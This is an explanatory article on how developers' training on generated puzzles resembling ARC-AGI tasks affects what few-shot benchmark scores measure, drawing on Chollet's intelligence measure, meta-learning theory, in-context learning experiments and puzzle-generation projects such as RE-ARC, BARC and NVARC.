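# Few-shot benchmarks when developers can generate training tasks that resemble the test

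## What a few-shot benchmark measures and what it leaves out

A few-shot benchmark tests AI systems by giving them only a few examples of each task before asking for an answer. The number of examples is deliberately too small for ordinary statistical training, so a high score should mean that the system learns quickly. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 with puzzles on coloured grids.

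In one such puzzle, the solver sees three pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after some transformation. It has to infer the transformation and apply it to a fourth grid. Suppose the developer spent the previous month training the solver on a million similar puzzles generated by a program. The benchmark result would still count only the three examples in the puzzle, with no record of the million used in training.

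*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a simple loop in which a model writes new tasks like the benchmark's, solves them, checks the solutions with a reliable program and trains on its own reasoning. The Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks this loop can produce millions of practice tasks. It also believes that something similar has already happened with the first two benchmarks, whether or not any developer intended it.

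### The format of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on that year's competition, describes the format that the first two benchmarks share. Each task is a puzzle with its own hidden rule. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, each holding one of ten values, usually drawn as colours. The solver receives a few demonstrations (the median is three), each an input grid paired with the output that the rule produces. It then receives one or more test inputs and must produce the full output grid for each, including its height and width. An output counts only if it matches the correct grid exactly. The solver has two attempts at each test input (the original 2019 version allowed three), and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

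ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a miniature example. Every input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and every output is the same grid with all four cells filled in that colour. The three demonstrations use colours 1, 4 and 6. The test input has one cell of colour 8, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. The rule is "fill the grid with the one colour present", and any input-output pair that follows it is an instance of the rule. Real tasks are harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one in which the solver has to crop the input to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each object into the hole of the same shape.

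The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) divides the tasks by who can see them. Public tasks are open to everyone. Semi-private tasks are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to outside companies' APIs when it tests commercial systems. It uses the fully private tasks to rank entries in its competition and never sends them to an outside company's API. The counts below come from ARC Prize's web pages for the two benchmarks, *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2*.

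| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, and companies whose APIs receive the tasks |
| Fully private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties |

ARC Prize has published two figures for the size of the ARC-AGI-2 training set. The 2026 competition report gives 400 tasks, imported from ARC-AGI-1, while the web page and the guide give 1,000. The larger figure is right, because the repository that holds the task files, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, contains 1,000 training tasks, some from ARC-AGI-1 and some new. The research group Epoch AI reports the same number on its *ARC-AGI-2* page. The figure of 400 matches the size of the ARC-AGI-1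 training set.

ARC Prize calibrated the three ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets to be statistically similar, and expects a solver's scores on them to agree within about one percentage point if nobody has overfitted. Anyone who downloads the 120 public evaluation tasks therefore has a representative sample of the kind of task in the hidden sets.

### Intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

The format grew out of Chollet's (2019) definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of what the system knew beforehand, what it experienced and how far it had to generalize. Chollet argued that skill alone is an inadequate measure because developers can raise it with more data without improving the system's ability to learn. The paper's example is a lookup table that stores past situations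 with the right response to each, and answers a new situation by finding the nearest stored one. Such a program hardly generalizes, but if the developer can generate unlimited data for a task, as with a video game, a dense enough table will play well.

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version also weights each task by how much the tester values it and averages over the possible courses of training. Chollet expressed the terms as amounts of information. S is the shortest program that solves a task well enough, H(S) is its length, and H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given x.

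- Skill is the average score on new instances of the task.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies, or (H(S) − H(S | starting state)) / H(S).
- Experience is the relevant information about S that the system receives in training, added up step by step and divided by H(S). Only information that is new to the system counts, so repetition costs a fast learner nothing.
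- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing once one has both the starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. It is zero if that simplest program already works on the test.

In an invented example, two solvers both answer a puzzle correctly. The first starts with 0.2 of the solution, gets 0.3 from the demonstrations and must work out the remaining 0.5 itself, so its ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second, which has practised on a million similar puzzles, starts with 0.9 of the solution, gets 0.05 from the demonstrations and works out the last 0.05, so its ratio is 0.05 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. The benchmark gives both solvers the same mark, even though the first made roughly nineteen times better use of its information by this definition.

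In Chollet's formal set-up, a system starts each task with only what its initial state contains, so practice before the test counts as part of its priors. That practice could equally be counted as experience, but either way it belongs in the denominator of his measure. A limit on demonstrations caps only the experience a solver gains during the test.

Chollet recognised that priors and experience also needed controlling. The 2019 paper lists the priors ARC assumes, a small set of Core Knowledge, which is the psychologists' term for innate human notions of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet wrote that testers should not use such a benchmark on systems with more extensive priors, which, read strictly, rules out the solver trained on a million puzzles. To control for experience, the paper recommends a test that nobody can practise for in advance, made of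 tasks for which nobody can generate new data at will. ARC was supposed to qualify because people had written most of its tasks by hand and Chollet thought the tasks ill-suited to artificial generation. Whether ARC qualified depended heavily on that judgement, which has not held up. The same paper does list possible overlap between tasks as a weakness and proposes public competitions to expose shortcuts.

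In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) criticized the formula because the length of a shortest program depends on the programming language, and changing the language can add a large constant to every length. Lengths of 1 and 100 give a generalization difficulty of 1/100, but adding a million to both makes the ratio almost 1. No program can compute these lengths in general, or even estimate them to within a fixed error. Gurevich nonetheless found it hard to deny that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence. The objection seems correct, and it means that nobody will ever be able to calculate a model's intelligence from the equation. It is less of a problem for the idea behind the formula, which is that if two solvers have equal skill, the better learner is the one that needed less exposure to the problem. Comparing solvers this way requires some account of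 what each one saw before the test, but no algorithmic information theory.

### Tasks that are new to the developer too

ARC's private sets keep the test tasks from developers as well as from their systems. Chollet distinguished system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. The difference shows when researchers give machines human IQ tests. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve geometric analogy puzzles. Evans knew the type of puzzle in advance and could write the solution method into the code. Chollet held that in such cases the developer solves the test. If we count the developer as part of the system, the two kinds of generalization are the same.

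A developer who builds a puzzle generator does something close to what Evans did, but less directly. The developer chooses what the practice puzzles look like rather than writing down the solutions, and the model gains skill by training on those puzzles.

The hidden tasks are still new by the letter of the definition, since neither the solver nor the developer has seen those particular puzzles. But Chollet's formula makes newness a matter of degree, because generalization difficulty shrinks as practice brings the starting state closer to the solution. On this second view, a private set ensures that the puzzles are unseen, but not that they differ much from what the solver practised on.

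The graded view looks like the better one, partly because Chollet applied it to other people's benchmarks. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower test game-playing systems on levels they have never seen. Chollet classed this as local generalization, because the new levels are further samples from a known distribution and not a substantially new task. He also objected that developers have the program that generates the levels and can draw as much training data from it as they like. ARC-AGI is in a similar position when a million lookalike puzzles are in circulation, but the ARC developer's generator only imitates the benchmark's source of tasks, so a great deal depends on how good the imitation is.

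### Another case of uncounted examples

Few-shot results can understate how much data was used even without generated puzzles. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) studied language models that receive a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Results depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and earlier researchers had chosen the wording by testing candidates on large sets of additional labelled examples. Their papers counted only the examples in the prompt, not the ones used to choose its wording.

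Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual relation, such as a person's birthplace. They gave each model five examples per relation and used only those examples to choose among up to 16 candidate prompts. They tried two ways of choosing. In cross-validation, they hid each example in turn and tested how well the model predicted it from the others. In the second method, they tested how well the model predicted each example from the ones before it. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt, which earlier work would have found with held-out data, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

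In this experiment, the uncounted examples were used only to choose one prompt out of sixteen, which conveys at most four bits of information. By contrast, training on generated tasks can adjust every weight in a model. The experiment does not measure how much such training adds to a score, but it shows that a small amount of unrecorded help can noticeably change a few-shot result.

Perez and colleagues also proposed that a method that tunes on held-out examples should be compared with ordinary supervised learning that uses the same total number of examples. They used a separate term, multi-distribution few-shot learning, for training a system on many small datasets from related tasks before it is tested on the target task. Practice on puzzles that resemble the test fits this description well. They objected to researchers comparing results from this setting directly with those of systems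 that had no such practice, but they did not call the setting itself illegitimate.

### Item, rule and task distribution

Calling a benchmark contaminated can mean that the solver has already seen the test items. In the miniature example, the training data would contain the grid with the single 8 and its answer, the four 8s. The solver could then recall the answer without looking at the demonstrations, so the score would not measure learning. This cannot happen while the test tasks stay private.

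A solver may instead have seen the rule, for example by training on "fill the grid with the one colour present" with larger grids and other colours. It cannot recall the answer, but it can use the demonstrations to identify a familiar rule rather than learn an unfamiliar one, which is easier. Chollet and colleagues guarded against this within ARC-AGI-2 by having reviewers compare the candidate tasks by eye. The reviewers treated two tasks as redundant if one program would probably solve both, and kept only tasks that did not overlap. This check cannot cover tasks that a developer generates privately.

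The solver may instead have practised on tasks drawn, in effect, from the same distribution as the test tasks, even if neither the test item nor its rule appeared in training. For example, the earlier puzzle combines cropping, rescaling and fitting objects into holes. A solver that has met each operation in thousands of separate puzzles only has to find the combination. The ARC Prize Foundation argued that, with dense enough coverage, such training can greatly reduce or remove the need to adapt during the test.

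Training on tasks that resemble the test is also the hardest of these to call cheating. People get better at puzzles by doing puzzles, and their improvement is generally considered real. This kind of training also doesn't break ARC Prize's rules. Its testing policy for outside submissions doesn't limit the computing power or money used for a pre-trained model, and ARC Prize's guide describes adding synthetic puzzles to the training data as one of the standard approaches.

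In practice, knowing a hidden task's rule is hard to separate from knowing the distribution the tasks come from. The more tasks a developer generates, the more likely it is that one of them has the same rule as a hidden task by chance, and nobody can check without comparing the developer's tasks with the private set.

In their 2026 report, Chollet and colleagues judged that this newer form of overfitting helps models on ARC, but said they could not precisely quantify how much. A high score may therefore mean that the solver is good at inferring unfamiliar rules from a few demonstrations, or that it has practised so widely that few of the rules are unfamiliar. Researchers can test whether a few-shot score still measures how quickly a system learns something new by giving the solver tasks from outside the practised distribution that people find no harder, with the same number of demonstrations.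 The score should roughly hold up if it came from fast learning and fall if it came from practice.

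## Why practice on similar tasks reduces the examples a solver needs

To solve a few-shot task, a solver has to pick one rule from all those it considers possible. Each demonstration eliminates some candidates. Practice does too, because a solver that has seen many tasks from one source learns which rules that source tends to use.

### Narrowing down the candidates

Suppose a solver starts with 2^30 possible rules, about a billion, and considers them equally likely. If each demonstration carries 2 bits of information, only a quarter of the remaining rules fit it. One demonstration leaves 2^28 rules, two leave 2^26, and after 15 only the right rule remains.

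A second solver has practised on tasks from the same generator and learned that the generator uses only 1,024 (2^10) rules, so this solver needs 5 demonstrations. Practice has given it 20 bits of information, as much as 10 demonstrations would have.

After three demonstrations, the usual number in ARC, the first solver would have about 17 million candidate rules left and the second would have 16. If those 16 rules all give different answers, the second solver has a one-in-eight chance of being right in two attempts, while the first has almost none. Both solvers got exactly 2 bits from each demonstration, so neither learned faster during the test.

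Practice can exclude some rules or just make some more probable than others. If each demonstration provides 2 bits of information, a solver that gives the true rule a probability p before the first demonstration needs about log2(1/p) ÷ 2 demonstrations. A rule with a probability of 1/64 therefore takes about three.

The second solver needs fewer demonstrations, but if a task's rule is not among the 1,024, it will never find the rule, however many demonstrations it gets. The first solver would still find it from 15.

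Real demonstrations vary in how much information they carry, whereas the calculation assumes 2 bits for each. An output grid of nine cells in ten colours can carry up to 30 bits, but it carries far less if most of the remaining rules predict the same grid, and a second demonstration much like the first adds little. The calculation also assumes that a solver can check every candidate rule. When a few demonstrations are enough to identify the rule, practice may help mainly by shortening the search, since 1,024 rules take far less time to check than a billion.

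### Meeting the rules in advance

A developer who can generate training tasks might hope to train the solver on most of the hidden rules before the test. Suppose the benchmark draws on K equally likely rules, and the developer generates M training tasks, each with a rule picked at random from the same K. The chance that one training task does not use a particular rule is 1 − 1/K, and the chance that none of the M tasks uses it is (1 − 1/K)^M, or about e^(−M/K). This is also the expected share of rules that the solver never trains on.

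With 10,000 rules and 30,000 training tasks, that share is e^(−3), about 5%. A solver that can only recognise rules from its training tasks could score about 95% on a test set nobody has seen, if the demonstrations are enough to identify which of those rules applies. With 10,000 training tasks, it could score about 63%.

Recall helps much less when there are many more rules. With K = 10^9 and M = 10^6, the solver sees only 0.1% of the rules in training, so it has to recombine what it has learned to score highly. It can plausibly do this when rules share parts. For example, if every rule is a sequence of three operations chosen from 1,000, there are a billion rules, but a million training tasks use each operation about 3,000 times. The solver therefore practises every operation even though it sees almost none of the sequences.

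*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes this difference formally. A solver that chooses among the tasks it was trained on gives zero probability to any task outside that set, so demonstrations can never make it choose one. It can still carry out such a task step by step if some plan breaks the task into familiar parts that it can identify. Errors add up across the steps, so longer combinations are riskier.

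Real benchmarks break several assumptions of the coverage formula:

- Rules are not equally common. If half the tasks use 100 common rules and the other half spread over a billion rare ones, a million training tasks cover about half of the test, and further practice adds very little.
- The developer's generator does not draw on the benchmark's own stock of rules. If it can produce only half of them, recall can never cover more than half, whatever the value of M.
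- Test designers select tasks. The reviewers of ARC-AGI-2 removed tasks that overlapped with one another, which probably makes common rules rarer in the test than in a random sample.
- Networks don't reliably learn a rule from one task, and they may partly learn a rule they never met from others that resemble it.

So nobody can calculate ARC's coverage from the number of puzzles a developer has generated. But the formula shows why a solver could still recall the rules of the test tasks even if the tasks themselves are kept secret.

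### Baxter's theorem

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved a general result behind the first calculation. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to favour some solutions before it sees any data. Baxter represented it as a hypothesis space, the set of solutions the learner will consider, and gave the learner a family of such spaces to choose from. The learner receives n tasks from one environment (here called a task distribution), with m examples of each, and looks for a single space that contains good solutions to all the tasks.

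Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, a space that works well on the training tasks will, with high probability, also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment. The number of examples sufficient for a new task then grows with the logarithm of the size of the chosen space. In the worked example, practice cut this logarithm from 30 to 10, so the number of demonstrations fell proportionally, from 15 to 5.

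For neural networks whose tasks share a set of learned features, Baxter derived an explicit bound. Each task needs on the order of k + W/n examples, where k is the number of features and W is the number of weights that compute them. Take k = 10 and W = 10,000, and ignore the constants:

| Tasks learned together (n) | Examples per task (k + W/n) | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
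| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Once the network has learned its features, a new task needs only about k examples, which is 10 here. Practice has cut the examples needed per task about 900-fold but increased the total number of examples elevenfold.

The theorem has limits even inside the environment. Its bounds are mostly upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer examples than they state. The guarantee also covers only the average over tasks, so if the average error is 0.02, up to one task in ten could still have an error of 0.2 or more. And the theorem guarantees that the features will carry over to new tasks only if the number of training tasks grows in proportion to W.

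Baxter also described an early experiment with Bartlett in which they trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others. The new characters came from the same writing system. The theorem gives no guarantee for tasks from a different environment.

### When a network stops recalling

Baxter's theorem shows what a suitable learner could do, but not what a particular network will do after training. Researchers have studied what trained networks do using in-context linear regression, a problem simple enough to let them compare a network with an ideal solver. Each task's rule is a hidden list of coefficients. The network sees example inputs with their answers, where each answer comes from multiplying every number in the input by its coefficient and adding the results. It must then predict the answer for a new input without further training.

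In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks with 20 coefficients. With 40 demonstrations, its error fell to 0.0006. The error was similar when they trained it on only 10,000 different lists of coefficients, whereas choosing the best-fitting of those lists would have given an error of around 0.5. The network must therefore have learned a method for working out coefficients that were not in its training data.

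In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which this happens. Each task had 8 coefficients, up to 16 demonstrations and random noise in the answers, and they varied the number of different training tasks. They compared each transformer with two ideal methods. One averages over the full list of training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the demonstrations. The other, ridge regression, allows for any coefficients that the source of the tasks could produce.

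With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformer more practice on each task without adding new ones. Below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra practice made it rely more on the list of known tasks. Above the threshold, the extra practice brought it closer to ridge regression, even though relying on the list would have given a lower training error.

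The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially over that range, so the network did not need to cover a fixed share of it. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12.

The new tasks in this experiment came from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues called them "fundamentally new", but they are in-distribution in the terms used here. The standard training run used 128 million sequences (500,000 steps of 256 each) to produce a network that can learn a task from 16 examples.

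The shift from memorising to generalising does not seem limited to regression, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports it in a balls-and-urns problem. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces the shift to two thresholds. The first involves training speed, because memorising takes longer as the training tasks become more varied, while the general method takes about as long to form as before. Beyond the second, the network probably lacks the capacity to store so many tasks.

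### New levels of a familiar game

Video games are a more complicated test. In CoinRun, a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Chollet did not count the game's generated levels as substantially new tasks.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained game-playing networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, giving each network the same amount of play. They then tested the networks, without further training, on unseen levels from the same generator. They also trained networks on unlimited levels, and on a second game, RandomMazes, in which the player sees only the nearby part of a maze. The table gives the percentage of levels solved in some of these runs.

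| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training levels | RandomMazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun, the gap between training levels and new levels shrank from about 33 percentage points to almost nothing with more training levels. In RandomMazes, the gap was still 12 points at 16,000 training levels, and closing it took many more. The amount of practice needed therefore depends heavily on the game, even when the same program generates the training and test levels.

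*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 generated games. The researchers trained networks on 100 to 100,000 levels per game and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained networks on a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first. These networks became competent at the early levels in most games, but shuffling the order showed that, without variety, a large amount of practice had taught them almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

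Justesen and colleagues, whom the 2018 paper cites, found that success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generators supplied the training levels. ARC developers face the same difficulty, because their solvers practise on generated puzzles but are tested on puzzles that people wrote.

### Tasks outside the practised distribution

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues extended the regression experiment to tasks outside the training distribution. Each task had ten coefficients, which can be pictured as an arrow of fixed length, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. They trained each transformer only on arrows within a certain angle of one direction, then tested it on arrows pointing elsewhere, with 50 demonstrations per task.

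When the training angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the training region and poorly outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including in directions left out of training. The threshold moved to about 135 degrees when the answers contained noise. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in a classification problem and in nonlinear regression.

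Narrow practice also had an advantage. With only a few demonstrations of a task inside the practised region, the specialised transformers beat ordinary least squares, the standard method that assumes nothing about where the arrow points. As in the worked example, they needed fewer demonstrations inside that region but failed outside it.

The 120-degree result is less impressive than it may sound, because a region of that angle covers about 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, so the transformers had practised on most of the possible tasks. In three dimensions, where the threshold was about the same, it covers 75%. Even so, the most distant test tasks at that threshold were at least 50 degrees from any training task. The transformers also showed some ability to handle tasks outside the practised region once the training angle reached 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of the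 ten-dimensional sphere. An ideal Bayesian solver that starts by assuming every task lies in the practised region could never choose a task outside it. The transformers did better, so practice had not eliminated the other rules as completely as it does in the worked example.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers with different angles and numbers of tasks. Some only memorised, some handled new tasks inside the practised region, and some handled new tasks everywhere. The last two groups would both score well on a test made only of tasks from inside the region.

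Other changes cause more trouble. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a different distribution, when the relation between inputs and answers changed, or when the test arrows were at right angles to all the training arrows. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a trained transformer was much more brittle than gradient descent, a standard numerical method, on problems with unfamiliar target values. This suggests that the transformer had not learned a standard general-purpose algorithm.

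More varied practice does not always help. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer when training and test tasks have different distributions. Adding more distinct training tasks lowers the error when the two distributions are well aligned, but can raise it when they are poorly aligned. The formula also shows that training on the test distribution itself is not always best. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) reports experiments in which similarity between training and test tasks mattered more than diversity alone.

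### Practice on invented tables

Practice on generated tasks can produce a useful skill even when the generator only imitates the real source. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* with TabPFN, a transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. They trained it on around 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones.

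Their generator first picks general properties of a table, such as its size and number of columns. It then builds a random network of causes and effects, feeds random numbers into it and passes them through simple functions, including small neural networks and decision trees, with added noise. The values at some points in the network become the columns of the table, and those at another point become the answers. The generator can also add realistic defects such as missing values. The transformer receives some rows with their answers and learns to predict the answers for the rest. Given a real table, it predicts answers in the same way, without changing its weights.

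Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real classification datasets and 28 real regression datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 on classification, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest conventional method at default settings. On regression, the scores were 0.923 and 0.872. In 2.8 seconds, TabPFN also beat a combination of the strongest classification methods tuned for four hours. Thousands of labelled rows are far more than three demonstrations, but in both cases the developer trains the model on practice tasks once, and each new task then needs less data or less work.

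TabPFN had never trained on real data, so these scores cannot come from memory of the test tables. This kind of practice is useful to people who need predictions from small datasets. The 100 million training tables matter only if someone uses the scores to measure how efficiently the system learns from scratch.

Later work shows that the match between synthetic and real tables still matters. In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), a version of TabPFN trained further on real tables outperformed its predecessor on 29 small datasets. But real data may not be essential. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) built a generator of more varied synthetic tables and made other improvements. Their untuned model beat a tuned successor of TabPFN that had trained on real data.

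*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports another gap, which appeared on harder benchmarks. Models of this kind did well when the training and test rows came from the same distribution, but fell behind tuned conventional methods when the test rows came from, say, a new hospital or a later period. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, adjusted the synthetic generator so that the practice tasks would better cover grouped data and other weak spots, and also enlarged and redesigned the network. The new model matched the best alternatives on grouped and time-ordered datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned conventional neural networks stayed ahead when larger datasets were included. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the generator.

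In theory, a solver with enough varied practice can need very few demonstrations for a new task inside the practised distribution, even if it has never met the task's rule. A high score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of fast learning from scratch. Outside the distribution, Baxter's theorem gives no guarantee, and the experiments show both success and failure, depending on the kind of change. When the tasks are arrows on a sphere, researchers can measure how far a test task lies from the training tasks, but nobody has an equally natural measure of distance between two ARC puzzles, so it is hard to tell whether a hidden puzzle is outside the distribution a developer has practised on.

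## How lookalike tasks are generated

The easiest lookalike tasks to produce use a rule that somebody has already worked out. A programmer studies an ARC puzzle and writes a program that generates as many random examples of it as needed. A solver trained on these examples practices only that rule. To train it on unfamiliar rules, the developer needs a way to invent them and must then check that the new puzzles make sense.

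### New examples of old puzzles

*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes RE-ARC, a collection of generators for all 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each generator is a program (the median length is 40 lines) that randomly picks features such as the grid size and the number, shapes and colours of the objects, then draws an input grid and the matching output. Every generator can produce at least 10,000 different examples, and most can produce far more. For the median task, generating 1,000 checked examples takes about a second.

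Hodel could have rotated or recoloured the original examples instead, but this adds little variety and can break the rule. If the rule is that loose blocks fall to the bottom of the grid, turning an example upside down makes them rise to the top.

To catch mistakes, Hodel wrote a second program for each task, a verifier that works out the correct output from the input. A generated pair counts as valid only if the verifier's output matches the generator's. The verifiers also solve the original examples, with exceptions in 11 of the 400 tasks. These checks can still miss a misreading of the puzzle, because the same misreading could go into both programs.

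A harder problem is that a few examples don't fully determine a rule. If every example shows three boxes, a generator could stick to three or allow ten. Hodel chose the widest reasonable reading. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any generated one within three guesses, but could not guarantee this.

Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, made the opposite choice. ARC-GEN covers the same 400 tasks but imitates the sizes, colours and numbers of objects in the originals. In one of these puzzles, the input has three pink rectangles on a cyan background of 15 by 15 cells, some of them with holes. In the output, each rectangle has a green border and the holes are yellow. The generator for this puzzle works as follows:

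1. Pick a random width and height between 2 and 7 for each rectangle, and a random position that leaves room for the border.
2. Start again if any rectangles overlap, counting a margin around each.
3. Pick a random hole inside each rectangle, which may have size zero. Start again if the holes cover fewer than six cells in total.
4. Fill both grids with cyan. Colour each rectangle pink in both grids, and colour the cells around it green in the output.
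5. Colour each hole cyan in the input and yellow in the output.

The generator can colour the holes yellow without solving the puzzle because it put them there, whereas a solver has to find them. Moffitt found that for most tasks, writing a generator was much easier than writing a solver, which helps explain why practice data for ARC is easy to produce.

For each generator, Moffitt also worked out by hand the settings that reproduce every original example of the puzzle. If the program above could draw only solid rectangles, no settings would reproduce them all. This check catches a generator that is too narrow to produce the original examples, but not one that also produces examples outside the original puzzle's range.

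The choice between a wide and a narrow reading makes a large difference. The BARC project, described below, includes solution programs for 27% of the same puzzles. When Moffitt ran these programs, they always succeeded on examples from ARC-GEN but only 3.7% of the time on examples from RE-ARC. A program that solves the original puzzle can therefore easily fail on RE-ARC's version. The wider version might still be better for training because it gives the solver more varied practice, but Moffitt did not test this.

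### New rules from a language model

A solver trained only on RE-ARC never practises a 401st rule. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, produced new rules by having a language model alter and combine old ones. Their method, BARC, starts from "seeds", which are programs that people wrote for puzzles in the public training set. Each seed contains a description of the puzzle in English, a function that turns an input grid into the correct output, and a function that draws random inputs. BARC then makes a new task in three steps:

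1. A language model reads some of the seed descriptions and writes a new description that mixes their ideas.
2. A search finds the seeds with the most similar descriptions. The model uses them as examples and writes the two functions for the new task.
3. The computer runs one function to get input grids and the other to get the outputs.

For instance, seeds for "draw a border around each rectangle" and "keep only the largest object" might lead to a new task, "draw a border around the largest object". Because a program computes the outputs, every pair in the task follows the same rule. Li and colleagues trained one model to predict the output grid and another to write the program, so the program was useful for training too.

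BARC's developers started with 100 seeds, then wrote seeds for 60 training puzzles that their models still struggled with. From at most 160 seeds they made 400,000 tasks, an average of at least 2,500 per seed. Adding seeds soon stopped improving their models, but adding generated tasks kept helping. They suspect that each seed contributes a few core concepts and that enough seeds cover almost all the important ones. If so, BARC mostly provides new combinations of familiar concepts, which could still be good preparation for a hidden test whose rules share parts with the public ones.

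BARC mainly checks that the code runs, so a working program may still produce a puzzle that duplicates another or that nobody could solve from the demonstrations. Moffitt reports that nearly a third of the seeds themselves produce incorrect results.

Sim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *GIFARC*, drew puzzle ideas from about 10,000 short animations they downloaded, rather than from ARC puzzles. They used a vision model to describe each animation, including what moves, what stays still and what general principle is at work. A language model then condensed each description into a sketch of a puzzle and wrote code for it, as in BARC. For example, an animation of water meeting an obstacle could become a puzzle about blocked flow.

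The three steps succeeded 94%, 81% and 82% of the time. If each rate applies to what the previous step produced, about 62% of attempts ended in a working task. The animations probably added some variety, but the prompts for the later steps also contained examples from BARC's seeds, which would make the results more like familiar puzzles. Some tasks also fall outside ARC's format, which allows at most 900 cells per grid. The average output grid in GIFARC has 1,125.

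NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, used generated puzzles on a similar scale to BARC. Sorokin and Puget, in *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, published 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered copies. NVIDIA, the chip company where they work, describes a pipeline that generated puzzles in stages, broke them down into concepts and used progressively stronger open-weight language models. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, add that a language model wrote both the puzzles and their code, and that the check was again whether the code ran. By their count, the final training set, which also included RE-ARC and two smaller collections, had 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, or about 31 per puzzle.

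The competition's limits on computing left too little time for long reasoning during the test. By NVIDIA's account, the team instead did the complex reasoning earlier, when producing the training data, so that the final models "only needed to recognize and adapt patterns".

### New rules from a list of operations

A developer can also generate rules without a language model by listing simple operations and having a program combine them. This takes little effort, but many of the combinations are simpler than they look. Ouellette (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI*, applied up to eight random operations to grids and found that the sequences often contained redundant steps. For example, rotating a grid 90 degrees clockwise three times counts as three operations but has the same effect as rotating it 90 degrees counterclockwise once.

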